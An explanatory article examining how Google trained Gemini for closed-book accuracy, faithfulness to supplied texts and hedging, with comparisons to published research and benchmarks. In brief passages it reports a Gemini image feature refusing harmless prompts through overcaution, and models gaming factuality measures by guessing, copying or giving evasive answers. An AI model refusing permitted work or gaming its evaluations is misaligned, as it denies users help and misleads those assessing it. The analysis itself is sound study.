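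Google also tested whether teaching the app's Pro model to understand images had made it worse at text, and found that it had not. The model trained on images and text scored 0.01 ± 0.01 against an equivalent model trained on text alone. A similar test would have been useful for factuality, to see whether learning to admit ignorance had made a model less helpful.

### No factuality figures for the app

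Google's table of factuality results in the revised text covers only API Pro, before and after the targeted training, with no equivalent for the chatbot. Google also introduced the three factual behaviors as things it evaluates "for our Gemini API models", so it is unclear whether it trained the app's models towards exactly the same goals.

Google did work on the app's factuality. The list of contributors includes five people whose leading roles in the Gemini app covered factuality. Before and around the launch of Gemini Advanced, Google also collected feedback on factuality and other topics from 120 frequent users and other prominent people, but it published none of the results. The revised text mentions a few tests that Google ran on both Gemini Advanced and API Ultra, such as hacking challenges and questions about dangerous chemicals, but it describes the outcomes in words, without separate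 scores.

The API figures could overstate or understate the app's factual accuracy. Search would have helped the chatbot with recent facts, but tuning it to please people in conversation may have made its responses longer, which leaves more room for mistakes, and its reward model may have put less weight on factuality. Measuring how often the public saw false statements would require testing the app itself.

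The nearest thing to an outside comparison of the two products comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses without knowing which models wrote them. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind it, lists Bard as a service, separately from models available through an API. In January 2024, Bard rose to second place with a rating of 1215, compared with 1122 for Gemini Pro through the developer API, according to Synthedia's newsletter article *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages and Hits #2*. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 93-point gap means voters would prefer Bard about 63% of the time.

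This sizable lead can't be credited to the app's tuning. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) reported that Bard was by then running a newer version of Gemini Pro. Its rating also rested on only about 3,000 votes, and Bard may have benefited from search and from the ranking of drafts. Voters chose the response they liked better, which was not necessarily the more accurate one. Google's claim at the December launch has the same problem. Hsiao wrote that outside raters preferred Bard to other leading free chatbots, but gave no figures.

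### The image-generation failure

Problems with the app's tuning became visible in February 2024, when Google withdrew its ability to generate images of people about three weeks after adding it, because some results were inaccurate or offensive. Google explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce the same ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

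Google named tuning as a cause, but Raghavan, a senior vice president there, did not specify which part of the system the company had tuned. The feature used Imagen 2, a separate image model, so the episode is poor evidence about how accurate Gemini's text was. It is better evidence that a tuned behavior may spread to cases where it doesn't belong, which is also the danger with hedging.

### Later models

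*Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025), the technical report on a later generation, describes a single post-training recipe, with more reinforcement learning than before, and does not divide the models into an app line and an API line. The chatbot and the API may still use different models, since Google may have left the differences out of the report, as it did in December 2023.

Tool use became more central to training. Google trained Gemini 2.0 to call tools such as Google Search natively, and Gemini 2.5 to reason about the results and search again, partly to check its facts. But Google still ran its own evaluations through the API of AI Studio, its developer platform. In those evaluations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, compared with 24.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

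## How was Gemini trained to answer accurately from memory, and how well did it do?

Google wanted Gemini not to "hallucinate incorrect information" when answering closed-book prompts. Besides the question about India's prime minister, both versions of *Gemini* cite a request for a 500-word speech in favor of renewable energy. Google calls it "semi-creative" because the user wants persuasive writing that will probably contain factual claims.

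For a definition, the Gemini Team refers readers to a 2020 paper by Roberts and colleagues at Google. Roberts's team tested how much knowledge a language model had stored in its parameters by having it answer questions without any supporting text, as in a closed-book exam.

The speech is the harder of the two examples because it may contain ten claims the user never asked for, while the question about the prime minister has one right answer. The model can leave out facts it is unsure of, but it can also invent a statistic, because speeches tend to contain statistics.

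### What Google disclosed about the training

Google described its training for all three factual behaviors in one sentence of the December text, saying that the team curated targeted SFT datasets and performed RLHF. The factuality score in the weighted reward presumably contributed too. Google didn't publish the examples, their number, or its instructions to the people who wrote and rated them.

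An invented example shows what such data might look like. For SFT, someone could write the speech on renewable energy using only claims they had checked, such as the fact that wind turbines burn no fuel. The model would then train to reproduce that speech. For RLHF, a rater could compare two speeches that differ in one sentence:

| Speech | Sentence | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Solar panels already supply half of the world's electricity." | Rejected as false |
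| B | "Solar panels supply a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity." | Preferred |

Speech A is more rousing, so the rater has to look up its claim before rejecting it, which takes time. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a measurement in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography of a well-known person. At that speed, checking 2,800 responses would take about 420 hours.

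### How Google tested the effect

Google compared the fully tuned version of Gemini Pro with a version tuned "without any factuality-focused adaptation". It tested both versions on all three behaviors, using a separate internal set of prompts for each behavior. For closed-book accuracy, human annotators fact-checked every response, and Google reported the percentage they judged inaccurate.

The December text adds that the results did not involve tools or retrieval. It describes the prompts as "primarily closed-book", so some may have come with a source.

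This is a much better baseline than PaLM 2 would have been, because both versions of Pro presumably had the same pre-training. However, Google labels the better-performing version "final stage of instruction tuning" and doesn't say whether the factuality training was the only difference. If the final version was also trained on better general examples, they may explain part of the improvement.

Another concern is that Google used tests of this kind to guide the training. The December text describes development evaluations, which the team used for "hill-climbing" during training, and assurance evaluations, which a separate group ran on prompts kept out of training. It presents the factuality figures as a sample of the development evaluations, so the team could see such scores while choosing its data and keep the choices that improved them. A model tuned this way will usually do somewhat better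 on the test than on new prompts.

### The figures and how they changed

The annotators found fewer inaccurate responses after the factuality training, but the two texts give different figures. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| | Without factuality-focused training | After full tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December text, "Gemini Pro" | 7.9% [7%, 9%] | 3.4% [2.8%, 4.1%] | 57% |
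| Revised text, "Gemini API Pro" | 6.7% [5.8%, 7.8%] | 3.8% [3.1%, 4.8%] | 43% |

Both texts say the rate of inaccuracy was "halved", which slightly understates the December result and overstates the revised one. The factuality section of the revised *Gemini* doesn't mention that the numbers changed or explain why.

The intervals offer a clue, because they show roughly how many responses the annotators rated. If the ratings are independent, the number is about

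n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / w²,

where p is the rate of inaccuracy and w is half the width of the interval. For the fully tuned model in December, p is 0.034 and w is 0.0065, which gives about 3,000 responses. The same calculation gives about 2,800 for the December baseline, though Google rounded that interval to whole percentages, so the estimate is very rough. For the revised text it gives about 2,400 for the baseline and 1,900 for the fully tuned model.

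Judging by the smaller numbers, Google seems to have done more than correct a typing error. It may have removed some prompts, collected new ratings or tested a newer version of the model, but nothing in the factuality section shows which.

The difference between the December and revised figures could also be mostly chance. With samples of these sizes, the December figures are compatible with a true reduction of about 46% to 66%, and the revised figures with one of about 26% to 57%, so a halving fits both. Chance is a poor explanation for the improvement after training, though, because the intervals before and after training don't overlap in either text. It's fairly safe to conclude that the final model made fewer errors on this test, but not that the reduction was exactly 57% or 43%.

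### What an error rate of 3.4% means

The December figure of 3.4% depends heavily on the prompts, so it isn't a general error rate for Gemini Pro. When Pro answered Natural Questions from memory, it missed more than half of them, yet even the baseline in the factuality test had errors in only 7.9% of its responses. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since an automatic comparison with a reference answer can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. But the factuality prompts were probably much easier too.

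The error rate also depends on the length of the response. Suppose a model gets 99% of its individual claims right and its errors are independent. A response with one claim will be wrong 1% of the time, while a speech with ten claims will contain at least one error 9.6% of the time. A developer could lower the error rate by training the model to write shorter responses, without making any single claim more reliable. Google didn't report the average length of responses before and after training, or whether annotators would judge a whole speech inaccurate because of one small error.

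The model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. For example, it might make errors in 79 of 1,000 responses before training. If it then learns to decline 100 of those prompts, including 45 that it would have got wrong, 34 errors remain and the rate falls from 7.9% to 3.4%, the same drop as in the December text. But the model has learned no new facts, and it now declines 55 prompts that it would have answered correctly.

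The test combines recall and caution in one number, and Google didn't publish the share of prompts that Pro declined, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from each. Users may well want a cautious model, especially for medical questions, but declining to answer is a different achievement from knowing the answer.

### How fine-tuning can increase hallucination

Adding more facts to the SFT data can make a model less accurate. If a demonstration gives an obscure botanist's date of birth, and the model learned nothing about this person in pre-training, SFT still trains it to produce the date. The model may eventually memorize the date, but it may also learn a general habit of giving specific answers without the knowledge to support them.

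In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google Research, tested this idea on the medium-sized version of PaLM 2.

The researchers first had to find out which questions the model could already answer. They asked the untuned model each question 170 times, using questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and varying the example questions in the prompt. They labeled a fact unknown if the model never gave the correct answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions about other facts.

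The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and its accuracy on the test had fallen. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u.

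Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 41% when the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and about 36% when it has fitted both.

The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. After brief training on unknown facts alone, the model still answered 95.6% of the questions in its best-known category correctly, but after long training on the same data, it answered only 55.8% correctly. The effect also spread to kinds of questions missing from the training data, so learning where an obscure place is located can make a model worse at naming the founder of a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes research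 showing that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which may explain this spread.

Fine-tuning can also improve recall without teaching anything new. With early stopping, a model trained on facts it had sometimes got right scored 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on facts it already reliably knew. Apparently the facts it had sometimes got right gave the model useful practice in retrieving knowledge that it had but didn't always use.

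Gekhman and colleagues tried one more remedy. In a dataset that was half unknown, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The original version had answered everything and got 43.0% right. As shares of all the questions, the results look like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
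|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, roughly the improvement Google reported for Gemini. But the share of correct answers also fell, which a measure of errors alone would not show.

The experiments covered one model and short answers, so the effect may differ for longer text such as speeches. They were published about five months after Gemini 1.0 launched. Google has not said whether it checked Gemini's targeted examples against facts the model had already learned. On Google's own prompts, the error rate fell, so any harm from unfamiliar facts in the data was evidently smaller than the overall benefit of the training.

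### Rewarding accurate claims

Unlike SFT, training on preferences can single out false claims, because a developer can rank two responses by their accuracy. Tian and colleagues found a way to do this without human raters. They worked with small Llama models from Meta and had them write biographies and answer medical questions. For the biographies, the method worked as follows:

1. The model wrote ten short biographies of the same well-known person.
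2. GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, split each biography into individual claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951."
3. A smaller model checked whether Wikipedia supported each claim.
4. In every pair of biographies, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred response.

They also tried a version that needed no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. This relies on the fact that language models tend to answer more consistently when they have learned a fact.

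The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, it reduces the loss

L_DPO = −log [1 / (1 + e^−z)], with z = β · [log (p_new(y_w) / p_SFT(y_w)) − log (p_new(y_l) / p_SFT(y_l))],

where y_w is the more accurate response and y_l the less accurate one. Before training, z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the accurate biography twice as likely and the other half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. RLHF can use the same kind of preference data.

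These are the results for biographies by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's general RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Preferences based on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

Meta's chat model, trained with general RLHF, produced more correct claims than the SFT model but also more errors, as one might expect if raters like detailed responses. Training on preferences based on Wikipedia increased the number of correct claims over SFT and removed most of the errors. Training on preferences based on confidence reduced both errors and correct claims, so part of its gain came from leaving things out. The researchers could see these differences only because they counted both correct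 and incorrect claims. Even the best model averaged two errors per biography, and many of its biographies would probably count as inaccurate under Google's measure.

Tian and colleagues also asked people to check the facts, to test for reward hacking. By their count, the Wikipedia method raised the share of correct facts in biographies by the older Llama 1 from 58.2% to 84.6%. The training also made the writing less conversational, which could lead ordinary raters to score a chatbot slightly lower.

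*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) develops this approach further, using DPO with preferences from several automatic measures, though its task is summarizing a supplied text.

This evidence makes it plausible that a reward for factuality helped Gemini, and not only by making it more cautious. It doesn't establish how Google produced its own factuality scores, or whether the method works as well on obscure subjects that have no Wikipedia article.

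### Later Gemini models

Google never released its factuality prompts, so nobody outside the company can run newer models on them. Researchers now use public tests of factual recall instead. One of the best known is OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions, many of them about very obscure facts.

Haas, Yona and colleagues, also from Google, reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition in the original, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They also removed questions that several leading models could all answer, to keep the test hard.

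SimpleQA Verified separates wrong answers from declined ones, which Google's 2023 test did not. The models had no search or other tools, and with tools they score almost perfectly. Three of the results show how differently models can behave:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
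| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those the model attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first by this measure, although it gave more than two and a half times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4. It almost never declined, even though it was wrong nearly half the time. (Tests that give little credit for admitting ignorance encourage such guessing.)

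Gemini 2.5 Pro is far stronger than Gemini 1.0 Pro, so its 43.6% also shows that the 3.4% from 2023 is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts used to measure it.

Gemini's factual recall has kept improving. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The tendency to decline questions it couldn't answer did not improve at the same pace. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from various professional and academic fields and penalizes wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro led it with 13 points on a scale from −100 to 100, mainly because it recalled more facts correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

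TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a "hallucination rate" of 91% on the same benchmark. The rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model with this rate that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly will give about 36 wrong answers and decline about 4 times, so far fewer than 91% of its answers are false.

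The Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026 appear to behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, and in October Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked its successor first on AA-Omniscience. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reported this rate on a revised version of the benchmark and called it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate has the same definition as before, a model that knows 50 of 100 answers would give about 2 wrong ones and decline the other 48. The drop from 91% for Gemini 3 Flash to 4.2% for Carbon isn't a clean measure of progress, because the models differ in size and were tested on different versions of the benchmark, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

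## How was Gemini trained to stay faithful to a supplied text, and how well did it do?

Google uses "attribution" to mean that the text in the prompt supports every statement in a response. In the December text, the Gemini Team wrote that a model instructed to produce a fully attributed response should show "the highest degree of faithfulness to the context". The revised text is slightly weaker, saying that Google aims to ensure this. Both definitions begin with "if instructed", so they don't cover a user who attaches a report and asks what the model thinks of the subject in general.

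Google listed four uses:

- **Summarizing a source the user provides.** A summary of a rental contract shouldn't mention a notice period that the contract lacks, however common such periods are.
- **Citing given snippets.** The prompt contains a question and several short passages, and the model indicates which passage supports each part of its answer.
- **Answering questions from a long source, such as a book.**
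- **Turning a source into another document,** such as an email based on part of a meeting transcript.

Each use allows different mistakes. A model can cite the wrong snippet for a correct statement, or write an email thanking everyone for a lively discussion that never took place. With a book, it may miss the relevant page. Gemini 1.0 could take in 32,768 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, so most novels wouldn't fit. The revised *Gemini* reports that, within that limit, Ultra retrieved a value from the start of a very long prompt 98% of the time. Attribution is harder than retrieval because the model also has to leave out information from other sources.

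### How AIS works

Google measured attribution with a method called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's statement as attributable if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]." The reader may draw simple inferences. For example, a source that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports a statement of his age at the release.

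The researchers, most of them at Google Research, had five people rate each response in two steps:

1. The rater sees the response and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of it is understandable. A response such as "it was in 2009, but it was white" fails here. The source stays hidden because a rater who had read it might fill in the gaps without noticing.
2. The rater then sees the source and decides whether everything in the response follows from it. The only possible answers are yes and no.

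The majority decides, and the AIS score is the share of understandable responses that pass the second step.

In one of their examples, a response fails because it includes a true statement that the source doesn't support. A user asks which musical contains the song "You'll Never Walk Alone", and the response describes it as a show tune from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical Carousel. The source is a passage about Liverpool Football Club, whose fans sing the song at matches. The passage names the musical and its two creators but doesn't give the year. The response is clear, so it passes the first step. In the second step, the rater can say "According to the passage, the song comes from Carousel" but not "According to the passage, Carousel dates from 1945", so the whole response fails.

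Raters also had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the response answered the question. In another example, a user asks when the British Invasion in pop music happened, and the model lists the bands involved. The source supports the list, so the response passes.

Judging attribution is quicker than checking facts. With practice, raters took an average of 73 seconds to judge a response in a conversation and about four and a half minutes for a news summary, while professional fact-checkers spent nine minutes on a short biography. Two raters agreed on the second step about 90% of the time. Attribution should also be easier for a reward model to score than closed-book accuracy, because the model can compare a response with its source if it receives both.

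### GopherCite, an earlier model that quoted its sources

Google disclosed no more about its attribution training than about its training for recall. But both versions of the *Gemini* paper refer to an earlier DeepMind project as an example of detailed citation, and its researchers published their method in full. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to support each answer with a quote. GopherCite shows how such training can work, though Google may have trained Gemini quite differently.

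GopherCite was a tuned version of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. It received documents from a Google search, or one document from the user, and wrote an answer followed by a supporting quote. While it wrote the quote, software could restrict it to text from the source document. This prevents invented quotes, but a real quote can still fail to support the answer.

The training went as follows:

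1. The researchers showed the untuned Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Human raters picked out the good ones, which produced a training set of about 5,000 examples.
2. A short round of SFT on these examples taught the model the format.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers. They also marked each answer as plausible or not (is it a sensible reply?) and supported or not (is the quote enough to verify it?). A reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs.
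4. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's reward, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

The researchers went through this cycle six times, each time collecting ratings of their newest models' answers.

Their reward model learned to predict both which of two answers a rater would prefer and whether a single answer was plausible and supported. The training loss was the average of the losses for these two tasks. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the multi-headed reward model in the December text. It shows that a developer can combine objectives by combining their losses, which is one possible reading of Google's description.

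The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Natural Questions and the requests for explanations from a Reddit forum.

| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
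| SFT and reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Human-written answers with human-selected evidence scored 83.5% on the short questions. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure could easily be off by six or seven points.

Reinforcement learning added about 10 points when the model gave one answer. Generating many answers and using the reward model to select the best added 14 to 30 points. When Gemini Pro launched, its API returned only one response per request, according to release notes from Google (2023). Developers could send the same prompt repeatedly, but they would have needed their own way of choosing the best response.

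GopherCite also used the reward model's score to decide when not to answer. When it replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of its remaining short answers and more than 80% of its remaining explanations were good.

Menick and colleagues also found that supported answers can be false, which is a serious limitation. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The correct answer is hard to support with a quote because hardly anyone has written that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Rewarding quotes can therefore favor a false answer with a quote over a true answer without one.

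### Gemini's attribution scores

Google gave the two versions of Gemini Pro from the closed-book test a separate set of prompts that required attribution, and human annotators checked every response against its source. These are the AIS scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Without factuality-focused training | After full tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December text | 40.2% [37.9%, 42.4%] | 59.7% [57.2%, 61.9%] | 19.5 points |
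| Revised text | 40.2% [37.9%, 42.5%] | 60.0% [57.6%, 62.1%] | 19.8 points |

In both texts the Gemini Team described the gain as an increase of 50%. This is a relative figure: the score rose from 40.2% to 59.7%, which is about 50% higher but a gain of only 19.5 percentage points. The share of responses containing something the source didn't support fell by about a third, from 59.8% to 40.3%.

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The widths of the intervals suggest that annotators rated about 1,700 to 1,800 responses from each version of the model. Unlike the closed-book figures, the attribution figures hardly changed between the two texts. A difference of 0.3 points is about five responses out of 1,700, so Google probably reported the same experiment twice with a small correction. If so, the "Gemini Pro" of the December attribution test is the model that the revised text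 calls "Gemini API Pro".

Whether 60% is a good score depends on the prompts, which Google didn't publish. Rashkin and colleagues' results show how much AIS varies from task to task:

| Task | Who or what wrote the responses | AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from a given passage | A small tuned version of T5, an older Google model | 87.9% |
| The same questions, with the passage withheld from the model | The same kind of model | 25.2% |
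| Summarizing news articles | A system that copies sentences | 99.4% |
| Summarizing news articles | A system that writes its own sentences | 87.2% |
| Summarizing news articles | Journalists | 54.1% |
| Chatting about facts from Wikipedia | People | 15.6% |

These results don't show that Gemini Pro was less faithful than a small T5 model or more faithful than a journalist. T5 worked from short passages that contained the answer. Google's prompts may have been much harder, especially if they included books and transcripts. The journalists weren't trying to pass this test. One of their summaries mentions that Blackpool's football team was at the bottom of its division, which the article doesn't state, perhaps because the writer assumed that sports fans knew.

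The news summaries also suggest that a model could easily raise its score by copying, since a model that lifts whole sentences from the source will seldom add anything unsupported. Copying may be just what the user wants in a summary of a contract, but an email written that way would read strangely. Google didn't report whether Pro copied more after its training, or how useful annotators found its responses.

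### What a failed response can look like

AIS counts a response with one doubtful word and a completely invented response as the same failure. These examples all come from Rashkin and colleagues' study:

| The source | The response | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The New York subway opened in 1904. | It opened in "late 1904". | An added detail |
| A text about "she" and "Veneman" | An award went to Ann Veneman. | The source never gives her full name |
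| Four basketball players each won an award three times. | They each won it four times. | A wrong number |
| A table of candidates for different offices | One of them "won" the election against the others. | A misread table |
| A history of the palace of Versailles | Louis XIV "was a very good person". | An unsupported opinion |

The first two would hardly bother anyone, since the subway did open late in 1904, in October, and the raters split three to two on Ann Veneman. The wrong number and the false election result could do real damage in a business report. Google published no breakdown of Pro's failures, so the 40% could be mostly harmless additions or include many serious errors.

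Length matters too, as it did for closed-book accuracy. Suppose each claim in a response has the same chance of being supported, independently of the others. Google's December scores would then imply the following:

| Claims per response | Supported claims before the training | Supported claims after the training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The tuned model added or distorted one claim in twenty if its typical response had ten claims, but two in five if it had only one. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a table will get several figures wrong at once.

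The strict score is still useful to someone who has to send the email. If four emails in ten contain something the transcript doesn't support, the sender has to check all ten, even if the typical error is small.

### The attributed question-answering model

On 13 December 2023, the day Gemini Pro reached developers, Google also released AQA (attributed question answering), which the release notes describe as a model specially tuned to answer questions from supplied passages. The notes don't name the model it was tuned from, so its behavior isn't evidence of how well Gemini Pro's attribution training worked.

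A developer sends AQA a question with some passages, or has it search a collection of the developer's own documents. According to Google's guide for developers, it returns three things:

- an answer based on the passages;
- the passages that contributed to the answer, so that the user can check them;
- an "answerable probability", which is the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be both correct and grounded in the passages.

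Google's example of a low probability closely resembles the logic of AIS. Asked "1+1=?" with only the passage "2+2=4", the model correctly answers 2 but gives the answer a probability of 0.02 because it doesn't come from the passage. In another example, a shopper asks whether an item is available in their size, and the passage gives the range as 5 to 11. The model answers that the item is available in sizes 5 to 11, with a probability of 0.03, because the shopper's size isn't given.

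AQA always attempts an answer, and the developer decides what to do with a doubtful one. Google suggested 0.5 as a starting threshold. Below that, an app could display a message that it couldn't answer, or pass the question to a general model that answers from what it learned in training. The message would presumably suit a hospital, while the general model might suit a trivia app. It is harder to apply a threshold to an ordinary Gemini Pro response, because any doubt has to appear in the wording.

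Because AQA was specialized, Google recommended passages of no more than 300 tokens and advised developers to use a general-purpose model for summaries and creative writing. AQA therefore covered citing and question answering, but not the other two uses on Google's list.

Google has since built citations into its tools for the general Gemini models. Its File Search tool retrieves material from a developer's files. In May 2026 the tool began to provide image references and the page numbers where information appears, according to Google's release notes (Google, 2026). Page numbers make an answer easier to check, but the cited page may not support it.

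### Testing for evasive answers

AIS raters ignore relevance, so a model can score well by saying very little. If a tenant asks which clauses of a contract let them leave early, the model might reply that the document is a contract between a landlord and a tenant. That reply would score well because the source fully supports it, even though it doesn't answer the question.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, tests whether a model stays faithful to a supplied text. Each prompt contains a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and an instruction to use only that document. Other language models judge the response in two stages. They first decide whether it adequately addresses the request, and a response that doesn't is disqualified, even if it is faithful to the document. They then check whether the document supports all of the response's claims.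 The original judges were one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the benchmark averages their verdicts because a language model may favor responses that resemble its own.

Automated judges are much cheaper than human annotators, but they can miss the same subtle additions that models make when writing. FACTS Grounding scores also can't be compared with Gemini 1.0 Pro's 60%, because the two evaluations use different prompts, judges and definitions of a good response.

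## How was Gemini trained to say that a question cannot be answered?

Google uses "hedging" to mean acknowledging that the model cannot provide a response, which is narrower than the everyday sense of softening a claim with a word like "probably". The December text of *Gemini* says the model should hedge in this way when a prompt is "unanswerable", and the revised text changes only "should" to "must". If a user asks for a launch date that the supplied meeting notes don't contain, "The notes don't give a date" is a hedge in Google's sense, while "It's probably 14 May" is still a hallucination.

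### Kinds of unanswerable questions

Google named two kinds of unanswerable questions and ended its list with "and so forth". A question can have a false premise, such as "In which year did Beethoven move to New York?" Beethoven never lived there, and a good response corrects the mistake. Google refers readers to a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues for more examples. A question can also be about a supplied text that doesn't contain the answer, like the one about the launch date.

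Google's definition is less clear about questions whose answer the model doesn't know. An obscure botanist's date of birth has a right answer, so a prompt asking for it is answerable even if this model can't answer it. Google's goal for closed-book questions applies here, but that goal is only to avoid incorrect information, and the model meets it equally well by saying "I don't know" or by giving the right date.

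Google could write one training example about Beethoven's biography and use it for Nano, Pro and Ultra, because the biography is the same whichever model is answering. But whether a model should give the botanist's date of birth depends on what that model learned in pre-training, so the developer has to find this out first, as Gekhman and colleagues did for PaLM 2.

Researchers at Meta have drawn up a longer list. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sorted unanswerable questions into six overlapping kinds. The examples here are invented:

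| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| False premise | In which year did Beethoven move to New York? |
| Underspecified context | A math problem asks when a train arrives but leaves out its speed. |
| Underspecified intent | "When did the war end?", with no hint of which war |
| Answer unknown | What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to break a promise if nobody finds out? |
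| Stale | "Who won last week's election?", when the model's training data ends a year earlier |

The first two rows roughly match the kinds Google named. Google didn't say whether it also trained Gemini on the other four.

Hedging is different from refusing to answer for safety reasons, although the two can look alike. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog. The question can't be answered without the dog's weight, so a good hedge asks for it. A model that declines because it doesn't give medical advice would decline even if it knew the weight. Google had reason to train both responses, since its list of harms included medical advice, but it discussed refusals separately, in its description of the reward model's training data.

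Hedging in Google's sense also differs from expressing a degree of confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which uses "hedge" in the everyday sense, found that such expressions are a poor guide to accuracy. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without any hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by the wording would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

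### What the training examples need

Google's one sentence on targeted SFT datasets and RLHF also covers hedging, and Google published no examples of the data. Examples of hedging alone would not have been enough to teach the model when to hedge. If every training question about meeting notes were answered with "That isn't in the notes", the model might learn to give that response to any question about meeting notes.

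A developer can avoid this with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the needed fact. One prompt contains notes with the launch date, and the example response gives the date. The other contains the same notes without that line, and the example response says that the date is missing. For RLHF, raters would prefer the direct answer in the first case and the hedge in the second, so the reward model would have to base its scores on the notes instead of always scoring one phrase highly.

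Kirichenko and colleagues made such pairs automatically, though for testing rather than training. They copied math and science problems that gave background before the question, then deleted the background from the copies. This takes little work and no fact-checking. Writing questions with false premises takes more work, because someone has to check that each premise is false.

### The result, and what 0% implies

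Gemini Pro hedged correctly on 0% of the test prompts without the factuality-focused training and on 69.3% after full tuning. An automatic system judged these responses, while people judged those in the tests of closed-book accuracy and attribution. Google didn't explain how the system recognized a correct hedge.

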